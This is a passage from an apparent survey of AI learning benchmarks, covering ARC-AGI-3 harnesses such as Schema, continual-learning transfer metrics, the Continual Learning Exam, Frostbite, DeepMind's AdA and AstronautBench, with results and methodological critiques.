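The benchmark still separates weaker models from stronger ones, including some that score similarly on ARC-AGI-2. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from the harness, which the foundation's list doesn't specify, but the gap seems too large for the harness to explain fully. Working out a rule from examples and learning a game's rules by playing it appear to be partly separate abilities.

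It's harder to tell how much of the top models' scores comes from training on artificial games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, because commercial developers rarely disclose their training data. The foundation believes this kind of training affected results on the earlier puzzles. The differences between the public and secret games limit what a model could gain from it.

### Writing the rules down as a program

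Several research groups got similar results on the public games by building better harnesses around weaker models. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes the model write its theory of the game as a computer program. The program takes the current grid and an action and predicts the next grid. It works as follows:

1. The model plays a little, then writes a program that describes what it thinks the rules are.
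2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and lists the cases where its prediction was wrong. The model corrects the program and tries again.
3. The model chooses a goal, and the harness searches for a sequence of moves that reaches it inside the program. This costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time and stops at the first surprise.

In ls20, the program might predict that an orange symbol will stay orange as it passes a marker. If the symbol turns blue instead, the harness stops, and the model has learned that the marker changes the symbol's colour.

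With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding harness, which also lets the model keep notes and run code. Schema finished every game using 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time, using the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the ten public games that took people the most actions:

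| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for plans | 59.2% |
| With rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at surprises | 52.4% |

Stopping when a prediction failed mattered most. On level 2 of ls20, the version that didn't stop assumed that refuelling stations could be reused. It made 42 more moves after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Search also helped, even when the theory was right. On level 5, the version without search predicted every past move correctly but worked out its route by hand, and took 233 actions compared with the complete version's 65.

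NVIDIA has reported a perfect score on the public games with a system named AVO, which used Claude Opus 5. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the score as self-reported. It doesn't show how much AVO contributed, because the 30.2% that TNW gives as the model's starting point came from the semi-private games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes another harness, gives a cleaner comparison. On the same 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 85.1% in NVIDIA's.

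A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence of learning. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show that such scores alone prove nothing. Anyone can also download all 342 human playthroughs, so newer models may have seen solutions during training.

It isn't clear whether the public games are easier than the secret ones. The technical report says they are easier for both people and AI, but the foundation's current testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the secret ones, but that could be because it had seen the public games. After the first milestone, ARC Prize reported that one entrant in the offline competition had found testing on public games a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

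Exposure to the games can't easily explain Schema's advantage over Claude Code, since the same model played the same games in both. Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a set of games that consist of short strings of text with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it. This is some evidence against the foundation's early worry that a harness built for some games won't help with others, at least when the harness only guides how the model investigates and leaves the model to work out the rules.

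Stronger models seem to need such harnesses less. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, gave models different combinations of similar tools. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with only plain-text notes, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Checking its theory against past moves still raised its score and let it succeed with less effort. Because the model was released after the games, Rodionov concludes only that the public set is saturated.

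Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) found much the same in *Tycho*. With the newest models, every version of their harness now averages at least 98.68% on the public games, so the versions differ only in action counts and costs. The GPT-6.2 models still use fewer actions when they have a program to consult. Claude models don't write one unless prompted, and they use fewer actions when the harness has the program repaired automatically.

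The Schema harness makes a model write down explicit rules, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly does something similar on its own. This fits the foundation's prediction that good harness ideas would end up inside the models.

### The offline competition

The foundation's annual prize removes many of these uncertainties. Entries must play games that only a small circle of people has seen, using one graphics processor, without internet access, and finish within nine hours. These limits rule out the leading commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that the top two entries at the first milestone scored 1.21% and 0.87%, and that its own later system scored 16.53%. In December the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

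Frieder's agent for these games scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It tests a guess about the rules with a short sequence of actions, then writes the result to a file. The files contain confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. They remain available when the model's context fills up, so the agent avoids the forgetting that limited GPT-5.6 Sol. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so everything the agent learned about them was in its context and files.

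After six hours, one of Frieder's entries switches to a set of weights that Frieder trained beforehand on records of the agent at work. Such training makes the model better at this kind of task in general, so it is the kind of preparation that the foundation tries to keep off its official leaderboard. The competition permits it because the competition is meant to encourage open research. Even so, the improvement from about 1% to over 70% within months, on modest hardware, suggests that the necessary techniques are no longer limited to a few large companies.

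No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's separate paper contest with a system that gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets it search that record with code. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness that solved tr87 but not bp35.

### What ARC-AGI-4 would add

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because of its 99.9% score. The foundation disagreed, calling Astra a major step forward but noting that it had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games are small, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has one fixed goal. Much of what people learn to do lacks all three properties, and in a job or a friendship there is no automatic signal that a goal has been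 reached.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. The foundation has also said it is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

A test of invention will be harder to score. RHAE relies on counting the moves taken to complete each level, which is possible only because each level has a definite end. An invention has no such end, so the foundation will need another way to judge whether an idea is new and good.

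## Tests of learning across a sequence of tasks

In ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, a model's notes last for only one game, so the benchmark doesn't show whether learning one game helps or hurts performance on the next. Researchers who study continual learning give a system several tasks in a row and measure how each one affects the others.

### Forward and backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the classical procedure. A system trains on the tasks in order. After each one, the researchers test it on all the tasks, including those it hasn't trained on yet. In this invented example with three tasks, the system scores 10% on each of them before any training:

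| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| After training on task 2 | 70% | 85% | 30% |
| After training on task 3 | 60% | 80% | 88% |

Backward transfer (BWT) is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. With T tasks, it is

BWT = Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i) / (T − 1), summed over i from 1 to T − 1

where R_j,i is the accuracy on task i after training on task j. For each task except the last, this compares the final accuracy with the accuracy straight after training on that task. Here it is [(60 − 90) + (80 − 85)] / 2, or −17.5 points.

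Forward transfer (FWT) is the effect of earlier training on tasks still to come:

FWT = Σ (R_i−1,i − bᵢ) / (T − 1), summed over i from 2 to T

where bᵢ is the untrained accuracy on task i. Here it is [(20 − 10) + (30 − 10)] / 2, or +15 points. The system got a head start on new tasks but lost much of what it knew about the first one. Its average accuracy at the end, 76%, shows neither effect.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained neural networks on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. An ordinary network that learned the versions in sequence and saw each example once averaged 53% accuracy at the end. With five passes through each version, it averaged only 43%, because backward transfer (the average change in accuracy on earlier versions after learning later ones) fell from −8 to −40 points. The network reached 89% after five passes through all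 the versions shuffled together, so it could learn all 20, but not one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores some old examples and limits any update that would increase the error on them. It reached 89% in sequence, with backward transfer of −2 points.

Other papers use the same names for different quantities. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) measures forward transfer after the system has trained on the new task, and compares it with a separate model trained on that task alone. If separate models in the example reached 88% on task 2 and 92% on task 3, forward transfer would be [(85 − 88) + (88 − 92)] / 2, or −3.5 points instead of +15. The system starts new tasks with higher accuracy than an untrained model, but finishes training on them with slightly lower accuracy than the separate models.

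### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

In 2018 DARPA started a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the five systems that the programme produced. Their domains were simulated homes, drones, road vehicles, an exploration game and the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

The evaluators compared each system only with its own earlier performance, or with a "single-task expert" that had trained on one task, because a score in a strategy game can't be compared directly with an accuracy at recognising chairs.

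| Metric | What it compares | Needed to show lifelong learning |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task, minus the score when the system first learned it | Above 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a new task after learning another one, divided by the score before | Above 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on an old task after learning another one, divided by the score before | Above 1 |
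| Relative performance | Performance compared with a single-task expert that had similar training | Above 1 |
| Sample efficiency | Improvement from experience, compared with a single-task expert | Above 1 |

In the invented example, training on task 1 raised accuracy on task 2 from 10% to 20%, a forward transfer of 2. Training on task 2 then lowered accuracy on task 1 from 90% to 70%, a backward transfer of 0.78, which would fail the test.

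The evaluators wanted several metrics because improving one can worsen another. A team led by the University of Pennsylvania tried two methods of recognising household objects. The method designed to adapt quickly learned faster, with a sample efficiency of 3.40 against 1.61 for the other, but it also forgot far more, with a performance maintenance of −20.81 against −0.44.

Some tests gave a system all its practice on a task in one long block, while others split the same amount into short blocks and mixed the tasks. A system in use could meet either pattern without warning. The evaluators also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers a skill after losing it, but they didn't find a metric that worked.

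### From weights to notes

An agent with frozen weights has to learn through notes and stored examples. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind, which kept a memory as it attempted tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world. Memories from earlier tasks raised its score on first attempts at new tasks by 13 points, and updating the memory further added another 7.

The classical measures need a small change for agents built on language models, because these agents already know a lot before their first task. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) keeps both kinds of transfer but measures forward transfer by comparison with an agent that has no experience of the earlier tasks.

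Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, turned seven existing datasets into streams of questions. After each answer, the agent learns only whether it was right, much as a chatbot might from a thumbs-up button. The score is the average over the whole stream. These are the averages for three inexpensive models of the time, on diagnosing patients and writing Python code:

| What the agent keeps | Diagnosis | Python |
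|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9% | 37.7% |
| Its latest answers, right and wrong | 55.1% | 33.8% |
| A searchable store of all its answers, right and wrong | 54.0% | 35.5% |
| A searchable store of its right answers only | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| Right answers only, in a store that three models share | 83.5% | 43.1% |

Wrong answers did harm even though the agent could see that they were labeled as wrong. For the last row, the three models took turns answering, so each could use cases the others had solved.

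A few worked examples written in advance raised the diagnosis score to 61.0% without any learning during the stream, so some of the improvement didn't require experience. Each stream also uses only one dataset, so the main results don't show whether learning one kind of task interferes with another.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) built *LifelongAgentBench*, which has sequences of tasks that share skills: 500 tasks with databases, 500 with an operating system and 396 with a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). They tested whether putting records of the agent's recent successes into its context helped.

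The small model Llama-3.1-8B solved 19% of the database tasks with no records, 41% with one record and 78% with 64. From the first record, it may mostly have learned what an acceptable answer looks like, since badly formatted answers are a common kind of failure on the benchmark and a single success seems unlikely to have taught it that much about databases.

Stronger models gained less. The larger Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 81% to 90%, while Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 82% to between 71% and 77%, depending on the number of records. More records didn't always help the small model either. Its score on the operating-system tasks rose from 43% to 50% with four records, then dropped to 42% with 32 records. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material and the length of the context.

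### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, uses professional work instead of short questions. More than 50 experts wrote 600 assignments, arranged in 120 "ladders" of five levels each, covering 89 professional roles in fields such as finance, healthcare, law and engineering. The agent works with real files and 19 simulated applications, including email and shared drives. It must pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failed.

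In one ladder, the agent plays an engineer who checks processor designs. The team's chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core, and newer versions fix bugs and security problems.

1. The agent compares the old version with the latest one, lists every changed connection and setting, and works out which fixes affect the team's chip.
2. A colleague doubts a counter that records how many instructions the processor has completed. The agent takes the relevant fixes from its list, runs tests on a simulation and explains each wrong reading.
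3. The team decides to keep the old core and patch it. One fix depends on a signal that the old core lacks, as the agent should have found at level 1, so the agent has to adapt it. It then repeats all the level 2 tests.
4. A security architect has to approve the patched core. The agent rechecks its original list of fixes for a new build and shows which ones matter, without breaking the patches from level 3.
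5. Customers need a list of known faults in two chips already on sale, one with an even older core. The agent reruns its earlier tests on that core and corrects a draft wherever the measurements disagree with it.

Later levels can draw on five kinds of knowledge: skills with tools, information from earlier files, strategies that worked, a user's preferences, and the rules of a profession. In 88 of the 120 ladders, the instructions or grading criteria refer to files from earlier levels.

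Experts wrote a checklist for each level, with 26.9 items on average, and a submission must satisfy every item to pass. An AI grader checks the files and the state of the applications. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual items, but a single wrong rejection can fail a whole level. If the grader rejected one good item in a hundred at random, a perfect submission with 27 items would fail about 24% of the time.

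The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, with frozen weights. Each agent worked through all 120 ladders in the same order and could keep what its harness had stored from one ladder to the next. In one trial it had a single submission per level. In the other, a failed submission brought feedback that named the category of the problem but not the exact checklist item, and the agent could revise its work and submit once more. These are the results for six of the combinations:

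| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions | Ladders completed, two submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
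| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of levels and completing 28 of the 120 ladders. Across all 17 combinations, the median gain from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points. The exam did not include the newer models that lead on ARC-AGI-3, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The harness made a large difference. With two submissions, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory could explain part of the gap, but so could other differences between the harnesses.

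*Continual Learning Exam* also proposes five tiers of learning autonomy, each of which includes the abilities of the tiers below it:

- **T1:** Fixed rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and what it keeps.
- **T2:** The agent makes these decisions itself within one family of tasks, and checks and revises what it has learned.
- **T3:** It can do this in unfamiliar fields, without people designing a new procedure for each one.
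- **T4:** It designs its own investigations to answer a research problem that people have set.
- **T5:** It also chooses which research problems to pursue.

The paper places the memory systems of current agents such as Codex at T1, with signs of T2 because the agents can choose what to save. An agent's exam score doesn't determine its tier. A strong model that follows fixed memory rules could easily outscore a weaker one that manages its own learning.

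### What the exam's scores show about learning

A low completion rate may just mean that the assignments are hard. Level 1 of a ladder has no earlier levels to learn from, yet the median combination passed only 62.5% of first levels even with feedback. A combination that fails level 1 also loses the four levels above it. Later levels are longer, with the average checklist growing from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5.

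An agent that never learns, but has a 98% chance of satisfying each item independently of the others, would pass an average first level about 68% of the time. An average ladder has 134 items, so the agent would complete about 7% of ladders. The median combination completed 8.3%. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a steep fall from level 1 to level 5 can occur without any failure to learn.

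The median pass rate was 55% at level 2 among ladders where an agent had passed level 1, and 80% at level 5 among ladders where it had passed level 4. Agents reached level 5 on ladders that suited them, and there were few of these, typically 14 per combination. *Continual Learning Exam* warns that both this selection and the agent's accumulated experience affect the apparent improvement.

The 5.3-point gain from revision doesn't measure learning across tasks either. An agent that is told its spreadsheet has a problem may fix it and then make the same mistake in the next assignment. Some of the gain could also come from having a second try, even without feedback. Better evidence would be a higher pass rate on *first* submissions later in the sequence, compared with an identical agent without memory.

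The researchers did not compare agents with and without memory. They say a separate test could make this comparison by resetting the harness before each ladder and keeping everything else the same. That would show how much an agent gains from other ladders, for example whether something it learned about spreadsheets in a finance assignment helps it with the Ibex chip.

It wouldn't show what the agent learns within a ladder. To measure that, researchers would need to erase the agent's notes between levels but leave the earlier files and application records in place, since an agent can find last week's list of fixes in a folder without remembering it. The exam seems well suited to this test because it can already start an agent partway up a ladder with prepared files.

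### Agents with and without memory

Other benchmarks from 2026 do make the comparison. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only through experience. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

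Asawa and colleagues run each system with its history and again without it, then calculate

gain = (score with history − score without history) / (maximum score − score without history)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Dividing by the possible gain makes the comparison fairer to strong models, which have less room to improve.

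The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest kind of memory, which keeps the whole conversation in context. With GPT-5.4, this method gave a gain of 20.1%, about the same as the 20.2% from the memory system Mem0. A notepad that the model edited itself gave only 7.8%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as keeping the conversation.

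A summary loses details that may matter later. Asawa and colleagues also found agents holding on to early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. But the sequences contain only tens of tasks. Over months of work, an agent couldn't keep everything in context, so a good system for choosing what to save would matter more.

The value of memory also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* therefore compares sequences designed to let agents reuse earlier solutions against sequences that don't guarantee this. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked tasks in each of five fields. It found that working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely across models and fields. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares embodied agents with and without practice on related tasks.

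Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested agents on short machine-learning research problems, such as forecasting electricity use. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem and worked through sequences of three to five related ones. One copy kept its session and files throughout, while the other started afresh each time. The researchers put all scores on a 100-point scale. "Speed" in this table is the average, over the 30 minutes, of the best score so far:

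| Agent | Effect of memory on speed | Effect on final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory helped every agent find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. On average, the agents with memory led by 24 points a quarter of the way through and by 1.2 points at the end. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from starting with a better one. After that, memory did not generally appear to make agents better at improving their solutions.

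The smaller speed gains may partly be noise. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, and when they repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, its speed gain varied by up to 7.1 points. In one set of problems, extending the 30-minute limit reduced the advantage of memory in both speed and final score, because the copy without memory had time to catch up.

The researchers also tested what kind of memory helps. Agents started every problem afresh, with either written lessons from earlier work on the same sequence of energy-forecasting problems, lessons from an unrelated sequence, or no lessons. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated lessons improved final scores about as much as the relevant ones.

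This suggests that the lessons helped those agents mainly through general advice or encouragement to work carefully, although the evidence comes from only one sequence of problems. Relevant lessons could also mislead agents. In one case, very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

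## Tests of learning a video-game world over repeated attempts

A video game can restart from exactly the same point after every attempt, so if a player does better on the tenth attempt than on the first, the task hasn't become easier. Researchers have used such repeated attempts to compare how much practice people and machines need and, more recently, to check whether an agent's knowledge of a world comes from exploring it.

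### The Frostbite challenge

In the 1983 Atari game *Frostbite*, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Fish are worth extra points, while bears, geese and the water are deadly. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before time runs out.

In 2015 DeepMind researchers reported that a deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play 49 Atari games, 29 of them at least as well as a person. The network started with almost no built-in knowledge, took the pixels on the screen as input and learned by trial and error which actions led to more points. It did especially badly at *Frostbite*, which requires planning several jumps ahead. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) made the game a challenge for AI by comparing how much practice people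 and networks needed.

A professional gamer averaged 4,335 points after about two hours of practice. The DQN scored less than a tenth as much after 924 hours, or 38 days of non-stop play. An improved network reached less than 3.5% of the professional's score after two hours, 19% after 116 hours, 46% after 231 hours, and eventually 83%. Random play gets about 1.5%.

Two of the researchers also tried the game. Each watched two minutes of expert play online, then beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice, scoring 7,810 and 6,710. One session each from two people is weak evidence, but luck can't explain such a large difference in practice time.

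By then another network had reached 96% of the professional's score, so a machine was likely to match the professional soon. Lake and colleagues thought such a machine would still lack much of what people learn. Someone who can play *Frostbite* can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by just a few points, or touch every floe exactly once. They can also teach the game to someone else. A DQN would need retraining for each new goal, because it has learned little except which moves raise the score. Even changing the colours of the objects would ruin its play. A tester could measure the difference by setting a new goal after training and counting how much more practice the player needs.

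A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience with similar problems, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines should also have to use rich prior knowledge to learn new tasks quickly. That is a reasonable research goal, but the comparison measures experience and ignores priors, in Chollet's terms, so hours of play alone can't show whether people or the DQN learn better.

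With enough practice, networks have since easily passed the professional. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) lists an average *Frostbite* score of about 10,000. Researchers now also test what a system can learn in the time the professional had. The Atari 100k benchmark allows about 1.85 hours of play on each of 26 games (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, 2025).

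That paper reports a score of 909 for the DreamerV3 system on *Frostbite*, while *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 3,377, or 78% of the professional's score. Results on this game also vary a lot between runs. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best system averaged 2,419 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1,468. These systems clearly learn much faster than the DQN did, but it's hard to say how close they are to a person.

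General knowledge hasn't replaced practice on Atari games either. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents each trained on a single game came first in 14 of 16 games, ahead of general-purpose models that could see the screen.

### Adapting to a new world in minutes

DeepMind tried to supply the missing experience by first training an agent on a huge number of other tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that this agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), adapts to new tasks about as fast as people do.

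AdA moves around XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The 2023 version adds rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might appear. A program generates the tasks:

1. It picks a goal, such as holding a black cube.
2. It adds one to four rules that the player has to trigger one after another to produce the objects the goal requires.
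3. It places the starting objects in a landscape, along with up to ten irrelevant ones.
4. It adds dead-end rules, which can use up something the player needs.
5. It chooses which rules, or parts of rules, to hide from the player.

This process can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. DeepMind drew 25 billion of them for training, which focused on those that were difficult but not impossible for the agent.

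Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent remembers its earlier attempts. Its weights stay frozen throughout the test. Only the last attempt counts toward the score, so the agent can use the others to experiment.

In one task, the player needs a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the player combines the right two objects, and another destroys objects the player needs. With only one or two attempts, AdA tries different combinations and either makes the cube or reaches a dead end. With eight attempts, it does almost as well on the last one as a copy of AdA given extra training on the test tasks.

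For comparison with AdA, 100 people played 30 hand-designed tasks. Because people would remember a task they had already played, each person played each task only once, with a fixed number of attempts between one and eight. Both people and AdA scored higher with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's. The human players also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

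However, the people had practised on 23 tasks, whereas AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at normal speed. As in *Frostbite*, the AI had far more practice than people did, but here it had that practice before the test. People could solve one task that AdA couldn't, which required using an object as a tool to move another. This almost never happens in XLand. AdA had learned to adapt quickly to the kinds of rules it had practised with, but there is much less evidence that it could adapt to anything else.

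### Correct answers without the experience

Language models start a game with a different kind of prior knowledge, mostly from text. They can often answer questions about a place without having explored it, so a correct answer is poor evidence that they learned anything there.

In *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to find an object in a simulated house and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along a reference route to it. The agent, a small model that could process images, never reached the object in 200 attempts. It moved about a metre on average and usually got stuck.

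It still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model got 45.4% without images, using only the questions, the answer choices and the name of the target room. Random guessing would give 33%. With images from the reference route, the model got 57.4%, so that route contained useful evidence that the agent hadn't collected.

Even the 57.4% overstates how much the model learned from looking at the images. 116 of the questions were about how many rooms the route passed through, and for 69 of them the number of images happened to equal the number of rooms. A program that counted the images without opening them would get 59.5% of these questions right.

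### A solar system that resets every 22 minutes

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tests whether an agent's answers come from its own exploration over repeated attempts. It uses *Outer Wilds*, a 2019 game set in a small solar system. About 22 minutes after the player wakes up, the Sun explodes and everything returns to its original state. The game has no experience points or equipment to build up, so only knowledge carries over to the next loop.

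The player needs that knowledge to make progress. On one planet, for example, an electrical layer under the ocean blocks the way to the core, but a player who has learned that jellyfish insulate against electricity can ride through inside one. Timing also matters, because some places open only partway through a loop and rising sand can trap a player who stays too long.

After each loop, the benchmark takes three measurements:

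- *Progress* is the number of named places the agent has entered and the number of rumour facts it has revealed. Rumour facts are short entries in the ship's log about places the player has heard of. Software attached to the game counts both, and the agent never sees the totals.
- *Knowledge* is the number of correct answers to 164 questions based on the game's fan-written wiki. Some are simple, such as who has the launch codes, while others ask how to do something, such as getting past the electrical layer.
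- *Support* is the number of correct answers for which the agent can point to evidence in its own recorded play. It has to name the loop, the video frames and its position at the time. A program checks that the recording matches, and an AI judge decides whether the frames show what the agent says they do.

The agent can also reply that it doesn't have enough evidence. A correct answer with support earns one point, a correct answer without support loses one, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing:

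score = 100 × (supported − unsupported) / 164

### Eight loops

The main run used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner. It received frames from the game and either wrote its own gamepad inputs or passed an instruction to a separate controller trained on five hours of human play. It also recorded all its conclusions in a knowledge base, with the frames that supported each one. It could add to these records but not delete them.

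GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each judged every answer. These are their results, using the GPT-6.1 Sol judge's count of correct answers:

| | Loop 1 | Loop 3 | Loop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24 | 34 | 44 |
| Supported, GPT-6.1 Sol judge | 18 | 21 | 26 |
| Supported, Gemini 4 Argon judge | 19 | 25 | 30 |
| Score, GPT-6.1 Sol judge | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Score, Gemini 4 Argon judge | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 |

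The share of the 164 questions answered correctly rose from 14.6% to 26.8%, but the judges found support for only 59% to 68% of the final correct answers. The GPT-6.1 Sol judge found support for 26 of the 44 final correct answers and none for the other 18, so the score is 100 × (26 − 18) / 164, or 4.9.

By that judge's count, the agent gave 20 more correct answers in loop 8 than in loop 1, but its score fell because 12 of the 20 were unsupported. By the other judge's count, its score rose. The judges' final totals differ by only four supported answers, but each of these changes the score by two points before scaling, because a correct answer earns a point if it is supported and loses a point if it is not.

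Oddly, the rule also gives a wrong answer a higher score than a correct answer without evidence. Yu and Tian want to penalise claims that the agent can't back up, but a wrong answer with worthless evidence receives no penalty. The separate counts of correct and supported answers are more informative than the score.

The agent revealed nine rumour facts in the first three loops and none in the next five. Meanwhile, the number of places it had entered rose from 44 to 57, and its knowledge base grew from 618 records to 1,046. Yu and Tian can't tell whether the agent stopped revealing rumour facts because of bad plans, an unreliable controller or a lack of time.

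From loop 4 onwards, 21 answers became correct, and for 12 of them the agent cited only evidence from earlier loops. It may have found or combined records that it had previously overlooked.

Those 21 new correct answers raised the total by only ten, so in at least 11 cases a correct answer must have later become wrong or missing. The agent never deleted a record, so this could be functional forgetting or ordinary variation in how a model answers the same question.

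With Gemini 4 Argon as the planner, the agent did much worse. It entered 30 places, revealed one rumour fact and ended with about 8% of the questions right.

### How far to trust the result

Yu and Tian did only one run of each kind, so another run with the same model might look quite different. They also ran GPT-6.1 Sol without the knowledge base, and it entered 47 places and revealed six rumour facts. That seems to favour the knowledge base, but only the agent with the knowledge base was told it would have to answer questions, which may have made it explore more carefully.

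Both versions could draw on earlier loops, since even the agent without a knowledge base could look at past frames. A comparison with an agent whose memory was wiped would have been useful because even random wandering would keep adding to the number of places entered. *VRL-Bench* (2026), which gives agents repeated attempts at computer tasks, does include an agent that retries without notes on its failures.

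The game also pauses while the model thinks. GPT-6.1 Sol took 2,509 actions over the eight loops, with unlimited time to think before each one, while a human player has to think as the sand rises. Eight loops for the agent are therefore not equivalent to eight loops for a person, and the study has no human baseline. However, when the model writes its own gamepad inputs, it can go more than nine seconds without seeing the screen, a handicap people don't have.

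A more serious problem is that both models may have read the answers during training, because the game has been out since 2019 and the questions come from a public wiki. Requiring evidence helps, because a model can't cite frames it never recorded. But a model that remembers the wiki could know where to find the evidence. Even when the evidence is good, the agent may have based its answer on something else.

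Asking the 164 questions before the first loop would show how much the model already knew. After loop 8, it left 116 questions unanswered and got none of the how-to questions right, which gives some reason to think it wasn't simply reciting the wiki. But it could have been holding back answers it had no evidence for.

The judges are the same models as the players. They almost always agreed on whether an answer was correct. On whether correct answers had support, they agreed 92.4% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol's run but only 61.8% for Gemini 4 Argon's. The GPT-6.1 Sol judge was stricter in both runs, so there is no simple pattern of each model favouring itself. But nobody compared either judge with a human, so both could be wrong even where they agree.

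### Games with invented rules

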